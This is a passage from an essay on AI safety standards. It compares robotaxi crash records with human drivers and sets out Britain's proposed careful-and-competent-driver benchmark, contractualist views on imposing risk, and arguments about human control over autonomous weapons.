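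The deaths will also be hard to classify. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). A count that ignores fault would probably include him. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

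The record also covers only one company and no driverless freeway trips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that freeways, where Waymo ran no driverless trips during the IIHS study, account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Cruise and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, reported crashes but did not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. To apply the comparative standard to every company, a regulator would first have to make them all publish their driverless mileage.

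### Better than which driver?

All these figures compare Waymo with the average human driver. That average includes drunk drivers, people reading their phones and people who have been awake for 20 hours. In its headline on the IIHS results, Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low".

The choice of which drivers to compare against matters most when the machine's advantage is small. Suppose sober, attentive drivers crash half as often as the average driver. A car that is 10% safer than average is then 80% more dangerous than a careful driver. It would save many lives if drunk drivers switched to it, but careful drivers who switched would put themselves and others at greater risk. Whether the car saves lives therefore depends on who switches to it, so comparing it with the national average isn't enough to tell.

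Waymo tests how well its software would avoid particular collisions compared with a model of an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". Nobody can convert the results into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A robotaxi most directly replaces taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Chen and Shladover compared the crash rates of Uber drivers and robotaxis in San Francisco in 2024, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but Waymo points out that no public data on such drivers cover a wide range of crash outcomes.

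A better-defined comparison is with the best cars that people can buy. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles, comparing Waymo's robotaxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have safety features that older cars lack. The robotaxis had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so newer technology accounts for little of the difference. It might account for all of a weaker driverless system's advantage, in which case a city would do better to encourage people to replace their old cars.

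The right way to predict how self-driving cars would change the number of road deaths is to compare them with the people who would otherwise have driven, including drunk drivers. But a regulator may have reason to demand more. No country accepts drunk driving as a normal part of travel, so it is odd to let a manufacturer's cars kill more people because drunk drivers raise the average death rate. Supporters of using the average driver as the standard can answer that deaths caused by drunk drivers matter as much as any others, and that rejecting a car that would have prevented some of them does nothing to enforce the law against drunk driving.

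### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has set a higher bar than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer with them than without. In June 2026 the government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which sets the minimum at the level of the careful and competent driver.

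The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault for an accident, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard for a machine that never gets tired, while others doubted that manufacturers could meet even this one.

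The present British government rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one that it could measure. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation that uses almost the same wording and is due to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. It argued that stricter rules in Britain would delay vehicles that are likely to save lives. This is Kalra and Groves's reasoning, applied to a higher starting point.

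There is no published crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so the government describes how they drive. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

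The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the next few years. Some police forces have had trouble collecting collision data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures also become available only after vehicles are on the road, too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise them.

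The weak point in the government's reasoning is the inference that if each vehicle drives like a careful and competent person, the fleet will be as safe as such people. A driving test for humans can be short because the examiner can assume ordinary human eyesight and common sense. The examiner cannot assume the same of a car, which might handle every hazard in its test and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. The Act partly covers this gap by requiring a yearly report on how the authorised vehicles perform, but that report will depend on collision data, which the government finds too sparse to use at the start.

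### When people want much more

Many people would not accept a machine that was only a little safer than themselves. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. They concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for people to tolerate both equally. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of present traffic.

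More recent British research supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. A survey by DG Cities, a consultancy, found that raising the standard above the careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support. The government also held six workshops on its proposed standard and found moderate support for it. Participants liked the standard better once they understood that it was above the level of the average driver. Some suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

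Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state road-safety officials, sees a double standard in how people judge driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect these cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

The level of risk people will accept does not determine which level is justified, but they may have good reasons for what they demand. A careful driver who demands a car several times safer than average may just want one that is safer than her own driving. Such demands can also affect how many lives a policy saves, because self-driving cars cannot save lives if people refuse to ride in them. Kalra's worry about a backlash had some basis, since Uber stopped its self-driving tests in Arizona after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

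Waymo's injury-crash rate is five to six times lower than the human rate, so on injuries it is already safer than the minimum Liu, Yang and Xu's respondents would tolerate. If its advantage on deaths turns out to be similar, the dispute about small advantages will matter less for Waymo than for competitors that are still some way behind it.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

A faulty software update can affect a whole fleet at once, and a crash rate averaged over past miles does not reflect that risk until such a failure happens. Waymo's cars have prevented about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths so far. One bad update that caused 60 such crashes before engineers could stop the cars would cancel that benefit.

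In principle, a comparison with human drivers could include the danger of a rare failure that kills many people. If a fleet had a 1% chance each year of a failure that killed 1,000 people, a regulator could add ten expected deaths to its yearly total and check whether the fleet was still safer than human drivers. That probability is hard to estimate because crash records do not contain it and the software changes faster than the records accumulate. Waymo pools the results of all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare, so its figures describe the average of past versions, not the version now on the road.

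The German commission thought society could accept the risk of a system-wide failure if that risk was low. It also considered automated driving justifiable only if conceivable hacking attacks would not do so much harm that people permanently lost confidence in road transport. A good crash record is not evidence that a fleet meets this second condition.

### Bad driving behind a good average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues that a good average safety record does not excuse driving that would be negligent in a person. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Such violations don't affect the injury rate unless a car hits a child. If a car did hit a child, the company could not answer the parents by pointing to the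 pedestrians it had spared elsewhere, just as no court would accept 20 years of clean driving as a defence from a human driver.

Supporters of the comparative standard can reply that a regulator can license a fleet because it causes less harm than people do, and still order the company to fix dangerous behavior when it appears. A software fix can reach every car in the fleet, whereas a penalty for one careless driver cannot correct all the others. But this reply concedes part of Koopman's point, since the regulator would then enforce a standard of conduct as well as a limit on average harm. Britain's draft principles likewise require a car to obey traffic law and interact safely with people at particular risk, whatever its total number of crashes.

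### Who bears the risk that remains

Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. A hypothetical city has 100 road deaths a year, 70 in cars and 30 on foot. Driverless cars reduce the deaths in cars to 30 but raise the deaths on foot to 50. The cars pass the comparative test because there are 20 fewer deaths overall, even though pedestrians face a two-thirds higher risk of being killed.

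Nothing like this appears in Waymo's record, where pedestrians have gained even more than other groups. But its published categories do not separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, and a company with worse sensors could have very different results. Under Britain's draft principles, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which leaves some room for a group's risk to increase.

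Even if every group gains, some people will die who would have lived if humans had kept driving. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which a car turns across oncoming traffic, already make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The remaining crashes will therefore kill partly different people. Airbags have likewise killed some people while saving many more. The German commission itself drew this comparison, and held that a death from a faulty airbag remains a wrong, but that the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything anyone could reasonably expect to minimise the risk.

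The commission explained why such a trade can be fair when it discussed how to program a car for unavoidable collisions. It compared the case to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Vaccination is beforehand in everyone's interest, even that of the people it later harms, because it lowers each person's risk. The commission would accept programming that reduces the number of victims if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It also ruled that those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice uninvolved people. If the same conditions applied to licensing, the cars in the imaginary city would fail them, even though they save 20 lives a year.

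## The case that a risk must be justified to each person who bears it

In the imaginary city, driverless cars save 20 lives a year overall but kill 20 more pedestrians a year than human drivers did. A pedestrian could accept these figures and still ask why she should face a higher risk so that people in cars can face a lower one. Some philosophers think the city must justify the higher risk to her, and that the total number of lives saved is not enough to do so.

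The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) gives a starker case in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas outside instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten people will die. A manager who wants the fewest deaths sends the repairman. Hansson argues that a manager could rationally refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him, though he does not claim that sending him would be wrong. The expected number of deaths therefore does not settle the question. Still, ten deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and many people would accept them only if the repairman had refused to go.

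### A right that would forbid almost everything

If everyone has a moral right not to be put at risk by other people, then nobody may drive, because every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die. Hansson, following Robert Nozick, finds no basis in the idea of a right for avoiding this conclusion by ignoring risks below some tiny probability, as British regulators nearly do below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. People who believe in property rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they have no principled reason to disregard a small chance of a large harm.

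Hansson therefore asks when other considerations override the right, and he rejects simpler answers before reaching his own. Accepting a risk whenever someone gains more than others lose would allow a factory to poison its neighbours for the benefit of the rest of the country. But if each exposed person had to gain from the risk, anyone could stop strangers from driving, since their trips do nothing for her.

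People can solve the driving problem by exchanging risks. You are allowed to endanger me by driving because I am allowed to endanger you in the same way, and we are both better off than if nobody drove. The exchange can also be indirect, as when I live near a factory whose product you use and you live near one whose product I use. But a system of exchanges could benefit everyone and still be unjust, if one class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final condition is that the exposure must be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed.

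Under this view, the operator of a driverless fleet must show that the fleet's benefits exceed its harms and must also justify the risk to each pedestrian, partly by what she gains from the fleet. A city that tested its cars in poor districts and ran the finished service only in rich ones would not meet this standard, however few people the cars killed.

### Judging before or after the harm

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, leads to a similar demand. Under this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare individuals' objections one at a time and do not add them up. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is receiving painful electric shocks, and the only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon concludes that the station should interrupt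 it however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

Risk makes this comparison harder because a person's objection can look very different before and after the harm. "Ex ante" contractualists judge objections by each person's prospects beforehand, while "ex post" contractualists judge them by what will happen to the eventual victim, even though nobody yet knows who that is.

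Suppose a city of a million people is considering driverless taxis. They would save each resident 10 hours of travel a year but add traffic and cause five more deaths a year. Each resident's extra risk of dying is 1 in 200,000 a year. If a person who dies loses 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours, each resident loses an average of 1.75 hours of life for each year of that risk.

| | If the city allows the taxis | If it does not |
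|---|---|---|
| Each resident's prospects beforehand | 10 hours gained, 1.75 hours lost on average | no change |
| The person who ends up worst off | loses 40 years | misses out on 10 hours |

The ex ante view permits the taxis because every resident can expect to gain about 8 hours. The ex post view forbids them because someone will almost certainly die, and that person's loss is far greater than anyone's loss of 10 hours.

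The two views may agree when a system saves lives. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the ex post view but would let ambulances speed if this saved two people for every one it killed. The strongest objection on each side is then to dying, so the two are equal, and the second person saved breaks the tie. Some contractualists reject this tie-breaker. If it works, the dispute matters more for AI that offers speed, convenience or lower costs than for AI that prevents more deaths than it causes.

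### Frick's argument and its critics

Johann Frick's main argument for the ex ante view concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Suppose a doctor were choosing for one child, Ann, alone. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to Ann, so the doctor should choose it. The same reasoning holds for every other child. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctor can tell the parents of each that the choice was best for their child.

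Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, finds this argument seductive but rejects it. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which have extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages with minor but permanent scars. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are painted so that you can't see inside, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box. The ex ante view then tells you to let the person in it die. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this right.

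The example is relevant to medical software, which often gives the same answer whenever it reads the same image. If a woman has a kind of tumour that the software cannot recognise, then even before anyone ran it, it was already going to miss her cancer. Her "1 in 1,000 chance" of a missed cancer reflects what the hospital doesn't know, much as in the case of the opaque glass. A pedestrian's risk from a driverless car is more like a real lottery, since it depends on where she and the car happen to be.

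*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) argues that this difference matters. If a victim's fate is already fixed, she has a full objection to her death, even if nobody knows who she is. If chance has yet to determine the victim, each person has only a small objection to a small risk. On this view, the woman with the unrecognisable tumour has a much stronger complaint than the pedestrian. But a woman whose cancer the software would find and a radiologist would miss has an equally strong complaint against not using the software, so the hospital still has to compare the number of women in each position.

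Steuwer's view also has an awkward result. Suppose exactly one Californian will die unless a man loses his leg. If the victim is unknown but her genes mean that a dust cloud will certainly kill her, Steuwer would let the man lose his leg to save her. If a random wheel will pick the victim instead, he would let that person die to save the man's leg.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists, now including Scanlon, favour the ex ante view or a mixture of ex ante and ex post. Frances Kamm's ambulance cases help explain the appeal of a mixture. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay would kill five patients on board. Similarly, a city could justify a fleet of driverless cars by its effect on everyone's prospects and still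 require each car to stop for the person in front of it.

### What consent can and cannot do

A hospital can let a patient refuse an AI reading and have a radiologist read her scan instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Scanlon's view that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own decisions, which helps explain why this option matters. If a patient had a good enough opportunity to avoid a risk and didn't take that opportunity, she may have to bear some of the consequences.

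Much depends on how good the opportunity to avoid the risk was. A patient has little choice if she must wait six months longer for a human to read her scan, or if she never learns that software will read it. Contractualists discuss a city that must remove hazardous waste, where officials know that public warnings will attract a few reckless people to the site and that more people will be hurt than if the waste were removed in secret. They still favour the warnings, because everyone has reason to object to officials who hide a danger on the ground that the public cannot be trusted with it. Patients could make the same objection to a hospital that hid its use of software because they might irrationally refuse it, even if the software was better than the hospital's radiologists.

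A pedestrian can refuse the risk from driverless cars only by staying off the streets. Requiring everyone's consent would not help, because one refusal would keep the cars away from everyone else. Hansson warns that people with such powers would block one another's plans and create "a society of stalemates". He also doubts that philosophers can rely on what people would agree to under ideal conditions, because nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to uncertainty would reach a consensus. Consent can therefore justify some risks to patients, but justifying the risk to pedestrians depends on whether the arrangement is fair and what happens to those who are hurt.

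### Paying for the harm

Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for such an injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each person who is hurt, or pay everyone $0.50 in advance and nothing later. Either scheme would cost about $5 million and have an expected value of $0.50 for each person.

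Debris then takes off Jeb's arm. It seems callous to tell him that he has already had his 50 cents, but Endörfer argues that the ex ante view gives no firm reason to prefer the larger payment. Jeb might be averse to risk and want the insurance, but he would accept a large enough payment in advance instead. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that we also have a duty to help injured people. If that duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be. If it requires enough help to make up for his injury, the ex post view can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

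For driverless cars, this is a good argument for making operators guarantee full compensation to anyone their cars injure, including people who never ride in them. But being able to pay compensation does not by itself justify imposing a risk. Endörfer notes that it would be wrong to point a mostly loaded revolver at someone's legs and pull the trigger, even if you could compensate them. And people who are killed cannot be compensated at all. He would therefore forbid the hypothetical city's taxis, which save some time for other people but kill five a year. He accepts that his view is demanding, and suggests that perhaps planners should not route aircraft over homes if they expect someone to die as a result.

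### When people accept a risk they should not have to bear

Social acceptance of the taxis would not make their risk ethically acceptable, because the residents who welcome them may not be the ones who bear it. Behnam Taebi (2016) argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that policymakers who look only at acceptance can overlook morally important features of a risk, particularly when it crosses borders or falls on later generations. His example is a nuclear waste store shared by several countries. A survey can measure the opinions of people who live near the store now, but not of those who will live there in 500 years.

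Taebi thinks good governance needs both kinds of analysis. He recommends combining them through John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements about cases, their moral principles and their background theories until these fit together. Public opinion may then be evidence of a mistake in the ethical analysis, and the analysis may give people reason to change their minds. For AI, van Lier and colleagues add that a low risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. They also ask whether those people can obtain protection or redress.

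### Risks that nobody can estimate

The ex ante view makes a small risk easy to justify by multiplying the harm by its probability. If nobody can estimate the probability, an operator cannot justify the risk to a pedestrian this way, because it does not know that her risk is small.

Expert estimates do not always remove the difficulty. Hansson points out that the chance of the experts being wrong may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else. He also argues that it is reasonable to take doubts more seriously when more is at stake. You might check a revolver, find it empty and say you know it is unloaded, yet still object if someone points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger. For similar reasons, a decision-maker should not ignore signs of danger just because they fall short of scientific proof.

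The absence of visible harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hansson explains that studies of human health can reliably detect an increase in a risk only if the risk rises by about 10% or more relative to its existing level. If a disease already kills one person in ten, a new hazard could kill one more person in every 100 without researchers noticing. Commonly proposed limits on acceptable risk of death are 1,000 to 10,000 times lower. If a screening programme introduced software and saw no rise in cancer deaths, that would not show that the software met such a limit.

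An operator therefore owes people some effort to find out whom the system fails. Even Frick's view requires this. As Rüger reports, Frick would allow a vaccine that is bound to fail some unidentified children if identifying them would cost too much. A developer with thousands of past scans doesn't have that excuse, because it could check at little cost which groups of women the software fails. Where doubts remain, van Lier and colleagues would have developers disclose them and then test further, add safeguards or narrow the operating conditions. If none of this can credibly limit the risk, developers should not deploy the system.

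It is harder to say what an operator owes to people who may not exist, such as a group whose scans the software cannot read. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing a revolver with one round in six chambers at a person with destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box rather than fire the revolver, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, whereas the box may be empty. The same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might hold 100 people, which Zameska attributes to contractualists' general refusal to add up harms. This implication is still a good reason not to apply the reasoning to AI systems, whose worst failures could affect many people whom nobody has yet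 identified.

### Whether everyone gets a veto

Critics object that if a risk must be justifiable to each person, any one person can block a technology that would help millions. This is a serious problem for the simplest ex post view, which would forbid most traffic and construction. Endörfer replies that the veto is much narrower. It applies only when someone is almost certain to suffer serious harm, and it does not apply if the victims will receive full compensation or if a ban would cause more harms of the same kind. With these limits, the veto mainly covers practices that will foreseeably kill people for the sake of much smaller benefits to others.

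The ex ante view has the opposite difficulty, because refusing to add up small risks can lead to many deaths. Frick would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%, even though the second option would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners it would save 20, and he concedes that if the number is large enough, the trapped miner should be left to die. This concession is sensible, but it relies on a separate principle that counts total deaths, so justifiability to each person cannot be the only test of a risk.

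Hansson avoids giving each person a veto by allowing a fair system to override the right not to be put at risk. A person can demand a fair share of the system's advantages, but she cannot stop it just by objecting. He calls his condition preliminary and does not define a fair share, so a regulator could not derive a maximum number of deaths from it. In the city where driverless cars endanger pedestrians, the condition would entitle pedestrians to insist on lower speeds, better sensors or some other benefit that made the whole arrangement worthwhile for them too, but not to ban the cars.

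## The case for keeping some decisions under human control whatever the system's record

Suppose an army had a drone that chose its own targets, and over 1,000 strikes it killed fewer civilians than the army's pilots would have. The drone would pass any test based only on whether it did better than the people it replaced. Many people would still object to letting it decide whom to kill, and some would object however good its record became.

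Defenders of human control over lethal force think that control is worth something beyond the errors it prevents. They would keep an officer in charge even if she never had an error to correct. By contrast, a hospital could reasonably give a radiologist other work if she never caught a tumour that the software had missed.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Armies already use such weapons, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. The people who launch these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

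### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this could stand trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly take the pilot's place:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
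2. The designers cannot fairly answer for the bombing, because they could not foresee or control what the weapon would choose to do.
3. The commander cannot either, because she did not pick the target and had no way of knowing that the weapon would.
4. Blaming the weapon is pointless, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. An army that uses such a weapon therefore fights unjustly.

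Andreas Matthias had already named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He held that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can know and control what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for its defects, and an operator who ignores the manual is responsible for the results. But a system that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias thought the gap affected civilian machines too, and that giving them up was unrealistic.

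The responsibility gap, where nobody can be blamed for the harm a weapon causes, is narrower than it looks. A commander may be unable to predict which target a weapon will wrongly attack but still know that about one in 50 of its strikes hits the wrong target. If she sends it over a crowded town anyway, she is reckless, just as a drunk driver is reckless without knowing whom he will hit. The gap remains only when everyone was careful and the weapon still did something terrible.

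Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest a way to close even that gap in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A senior officer could agree before a deployment to take the blame for whatever the weapon does. This would give the officer a strong reason to check the weapon and give the victims' families someone to pursue. The state could also promise to compensate the families whether or not anyone was at fault.

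Sparrow's supporters can reply that volunteering for blame does not make an officer deserve it. If she took every reasonable precaution, punishing her makes her a scapegoat. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that sometimes nobody will deserve blame, and they don't think this is unique to robots. Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance, and when a bridge within that tolerance collapses and kills people, there may be nobody at fault.

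The comparison is helpful, but a bridge does not select the people it kills, as the weapon does. The bombing of the surrendering soldiers looks more like a murder for which no one is responsible. But armies already kill people by mistake when everyone involved has acted reasonably on bad intelligence, and few people conclude that all war is unjust. Sparrow's first premise seems too strong if it means that every wrongful death must have a culprit. It is more plausible if it means that an informed person must decide to use the weapon and answer for that decision. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, likewise told government experts in March that meaningful accountability depends on meaningful human control.

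### What a machine cannot grasp

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations (UN) investigator on unlawful killings, gave the Human Rights Council an argument about dignity in 2013. It concerns what happens to the victim, whether or not anyone can answer for it afterwards. A fuller version runs as follows:

1. To kill a person without denying his dignity, someone must at least recognise him as a person and be able to spare him.
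2. A machine can match a body to a target profile, but it cannot grasp what a life is or what it means to end one.
3. A machine that decides to kill someone therefore treats him as an object, even if he is a soldier whom the laws of war allow the enemy to kill.

The machine would lack the fellow feeling that stopped George Orwell from shooting an enemy soldier in Spain. Orwell had a clear shot at the man, who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not fire, because the man was so visibly a fellow creature. A weapon that followed the laws of war perfectly could have killed the soldier, since he was a lawful target.

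Most killing in war is not like this. An artillery crew may shell a position 20 km away without seeing the people there, and a soldier who does see his enemy may hate him. A man who burns to death in a bombed building hardly seems better off because the pilot was capable of pity. Defenders of the argument can answer that the pilot could at least have refused the order, and that many people already condemn landmines, which kill whoever steps on them.

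The claim that machines cannot understand what a life is has also become harder to assess. The robots of 2013 could do little more than match shapes and signals, but today's language models can produce long explanations of why a surrendering man's life matters. Heyns's supporters have to argue that producing such an explanation is different from understanding it. They may be right, but philosophers have not settled what it would take for a machine to understand anything.

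In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called for new rules on autonomous weapons. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (AsiaOne, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that target military equipment. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists missiles, tanks, radars and warships as examples. A tank usually has people inside, so a machine that decides to destroy one also decides to kill its crew. The dignity argument does not explain why that is better than deciding to kill the same soldiers after they climb out.

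The committee's other reasons are good ones, but they concern risk. It doubts that autonomous weapons could target people in a realistic battle without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. A weapon that could reliably recognise surrender would weaken the first reason, and only the objection to delegating life-and-death decisions would remain at full strength.

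### The power to change course

A government may have reasons to stop an attack that have nothing to do with the weapon's accuracy. It might agree to a ceasefire an hour after launch, learn that hostages are in the building, or decide that the war is no longer worth fighting. Nobody can program every such reason into a weapon beforehand. The right to use force also belongs to people who answer to a government and its public, and they keep the right to change their minds after a machine has started carrying out their decision. They therefore need to be able to stop the machine, even if it makes no mistakes.

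The International Committee of the Red Cross gives an example of how quickly a target's legal status can change. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to carry soldiers, but loses that status when it goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. A weapon still searching for the bus would then kill civilians, even though the bus was a lawful target when the officer launched the weapon.

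Speed adds to the danger. If two countries station autonomous drones along a border, one drone's mistake could set off a reply and a counter-reply before either government knew that anything had happened, even though each drone might be following its instructions correctly.

This argument calls for limits on how long and how far a weapon may operate alone, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The committee asks for such limits on every autonomous weapon it would still allow. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two, so a commander has little time to change her mind. She has much more time to do so when a drone circles for six hours.

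Requiring human control over drones has military drawbacks. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that needs permission to attack may fail when it loses its link. If an army builds in a way to recall a drone, the enemy may also learn to use it. A preset time limit avoids both problems but doesn't let a commander stop the drone early.

### Meaningful human control

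Campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control", but for years nobody defined the phrase precisely. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a part of her mind that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to people and machines working together, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

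One proposed condition for human control, called "tracking", is that the whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good test is to change the facts and see whether the behaviour changes. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, his enemies have a reason not to shoot him. A weapon that fires anyway does not track that reason, even if aiming at him was justified a moment before.

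The other condition, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive.

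Under this definition, meaningful control does not require a person to approve each action, and approval is not enough if she has no idea what the system is doing.

### A defence with 20 seconds to act

If a warship's radar detects 12 missiles 20 km away, each travelling at 1 km per second, the crew has 20 seconds before they hit, or less than two seconds per missile. An officer cannot examine each one and decide whether to fire in that time. If meaningful control required her to approve every shot, the crew could not both keep that control and save the ship.

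The tracking condition requires the ship's defences to respond to what the crew has reason to do, which is to stop missiles without hitting airliners or friendly aircraft. On the open sea, the defences can probably do this by measuring speed and direction and checking for identification signals. The task is harder near a busy airport. An airliner with a broken transponder gives the crew a strong reason to hold fire, but the defences do not track that reason if the software cannot distinguish the airliner from an attacker.

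The officer who switches on the automatic mode meets the tracing condition only if she knows how the software classifies objects, what else is flying nearby and how the software has failed before. She exercises her judgement when she decides whether to turn the system on, where and for how long. An officer who only follows a checklist may not meet the condition, in which case someone further up the chain of command must meet it.

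A ship at sea can therefore pass both tests without a human deciding about any particular missile. The Red Cross committee reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It calls missiles "military objectives by nature" and thinks weapons that attack such objects are much less likely to hit something that has become civilian.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

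A British inquiry found that the software's criteria were much too broad, because they covered radar-seeking missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq might have had. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had trained for generic threats. The people who fired made the final decision but had little meaningful control, because the software did not distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft and they did not understand how it classified them.

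The definition is less helpful when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A weapon that responds perfectly to a commander who wants to destroy a village is under close control, but not a kind worth defending. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude this case by requiring the weapon to respond to moral reasons, so somebody must first decide what those reasons are.

They also do not specify how well an officer must understand the system. This matters for weapons that use neural networks, because even the engineers may not know which features of an image made the network identify a truck as a missile launcher. An officer could still know from testing how often the network makes this mistake and in what conditions. That might be enough for a defensive weapon that fires only at fast objects over the sea, but it seems far from enough for a drone that targets people in a city.

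### When the machine is more accurate

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and an army can program it to hold fire when a soldier would shoot to save his own life.

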